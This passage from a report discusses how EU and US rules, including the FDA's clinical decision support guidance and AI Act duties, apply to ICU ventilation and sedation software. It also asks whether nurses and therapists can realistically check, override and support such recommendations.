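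The European Parliament's health committee voted on the device reform on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee kept most of the Commission's proposal. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients, though its members have a commercial interest in independent testing. Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to a Council of the EU progress report (2026).

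American law approaches the subject differently. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's final guidance, explains which programs for health professionals fall outside its regulation of medical devices. A program has to meet all four of these conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from sensors and laboratory instruments.
- It works with medical information, such as a test result or a clinical guideline.
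- It supports a professional's decision and does not direct or replace it.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

For the last condition, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the software works, the data behind it and its validation results. It also says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet this condition, because the user is unlikely to have time for an independent review. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has not defined which decisions are time-critical.

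Much ICU software will therefore count as a device. Beacon and the muscle monitor in the Scottish sedation trial both analyse continuous sensor readings, so they would fail the first condition. A program that applied written rules to occasional blood gas results or sedation scores would be more likely to meet it. It is unclear whether lowering a tidal volume over the next two hours is time-critical. Software that fails a condition is not illegal, but its maker may have to satisfy the FDA's requirements for safety and effectiveness. The guidance is not binding, and its conditions concern how the agency classifies software, not how a hospital has to supervise it.

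### Whether bedside staff can carry out these duties

Staff can easily check some recommendations themselves. A therapist can see that the plateau pressure is 34, that the rule sets a limit of 30, and that the patient's height is recorded correctly. With a reinforcement learning model, the therapist can check the inputs and compare the advice with guidelines, but cannot check the prediction that this patient will do better on the recommended settings. The explanations in the sepsis experiments did not clearly help physicians check such predictions. A model's validation results would help a hospital decide whether to buy it, but a nurse could not use them to determine whether a particular recommendation is wrong.

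The duty to enable awareness of automation bias may be the easiest to meet formally but the hardest to make effective, because a training session can make staff aware of the problem without improving their ability to spot a bad recommendation. Physicians in the London simulation missed some extreme errors even without time pressure. The FDA is concerned that automation bias increases when there is little time, a situation the experiment did not cover.

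Letting staff override a recommendation is technically simple. The obstacle is more often social, as with the Intermountain therapists who were unsure when they were allowed to depart from an instruction. A hospital could fix much of this by telling staff in writing that they may decline advice and whom to call when they are unsure. A stop button for closed-loop ventilation needs more thought, because the patient still needs ventilation after someone presses it. The machine would have to continue with known, safe settings, and someone would have to be free to take over.

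Providing adequate support may be the most expensive duty. In the field study of awakening trials, a therapist working alone had more work than could be finished before rounds. A therapist in that position could be competent, trained and authorised and still not have time to examine a recommendation. Article 26 requires "the necessary support" but sets no staffing level.

Nobody appears to have measured what share of bad ventilator and sedation advice staff catch at the bedside. A hospital could start by having its own nurses and therapists treat simulated patients, with some deliberately wrong recommendations mixed in, preferably near the end of a night shift.
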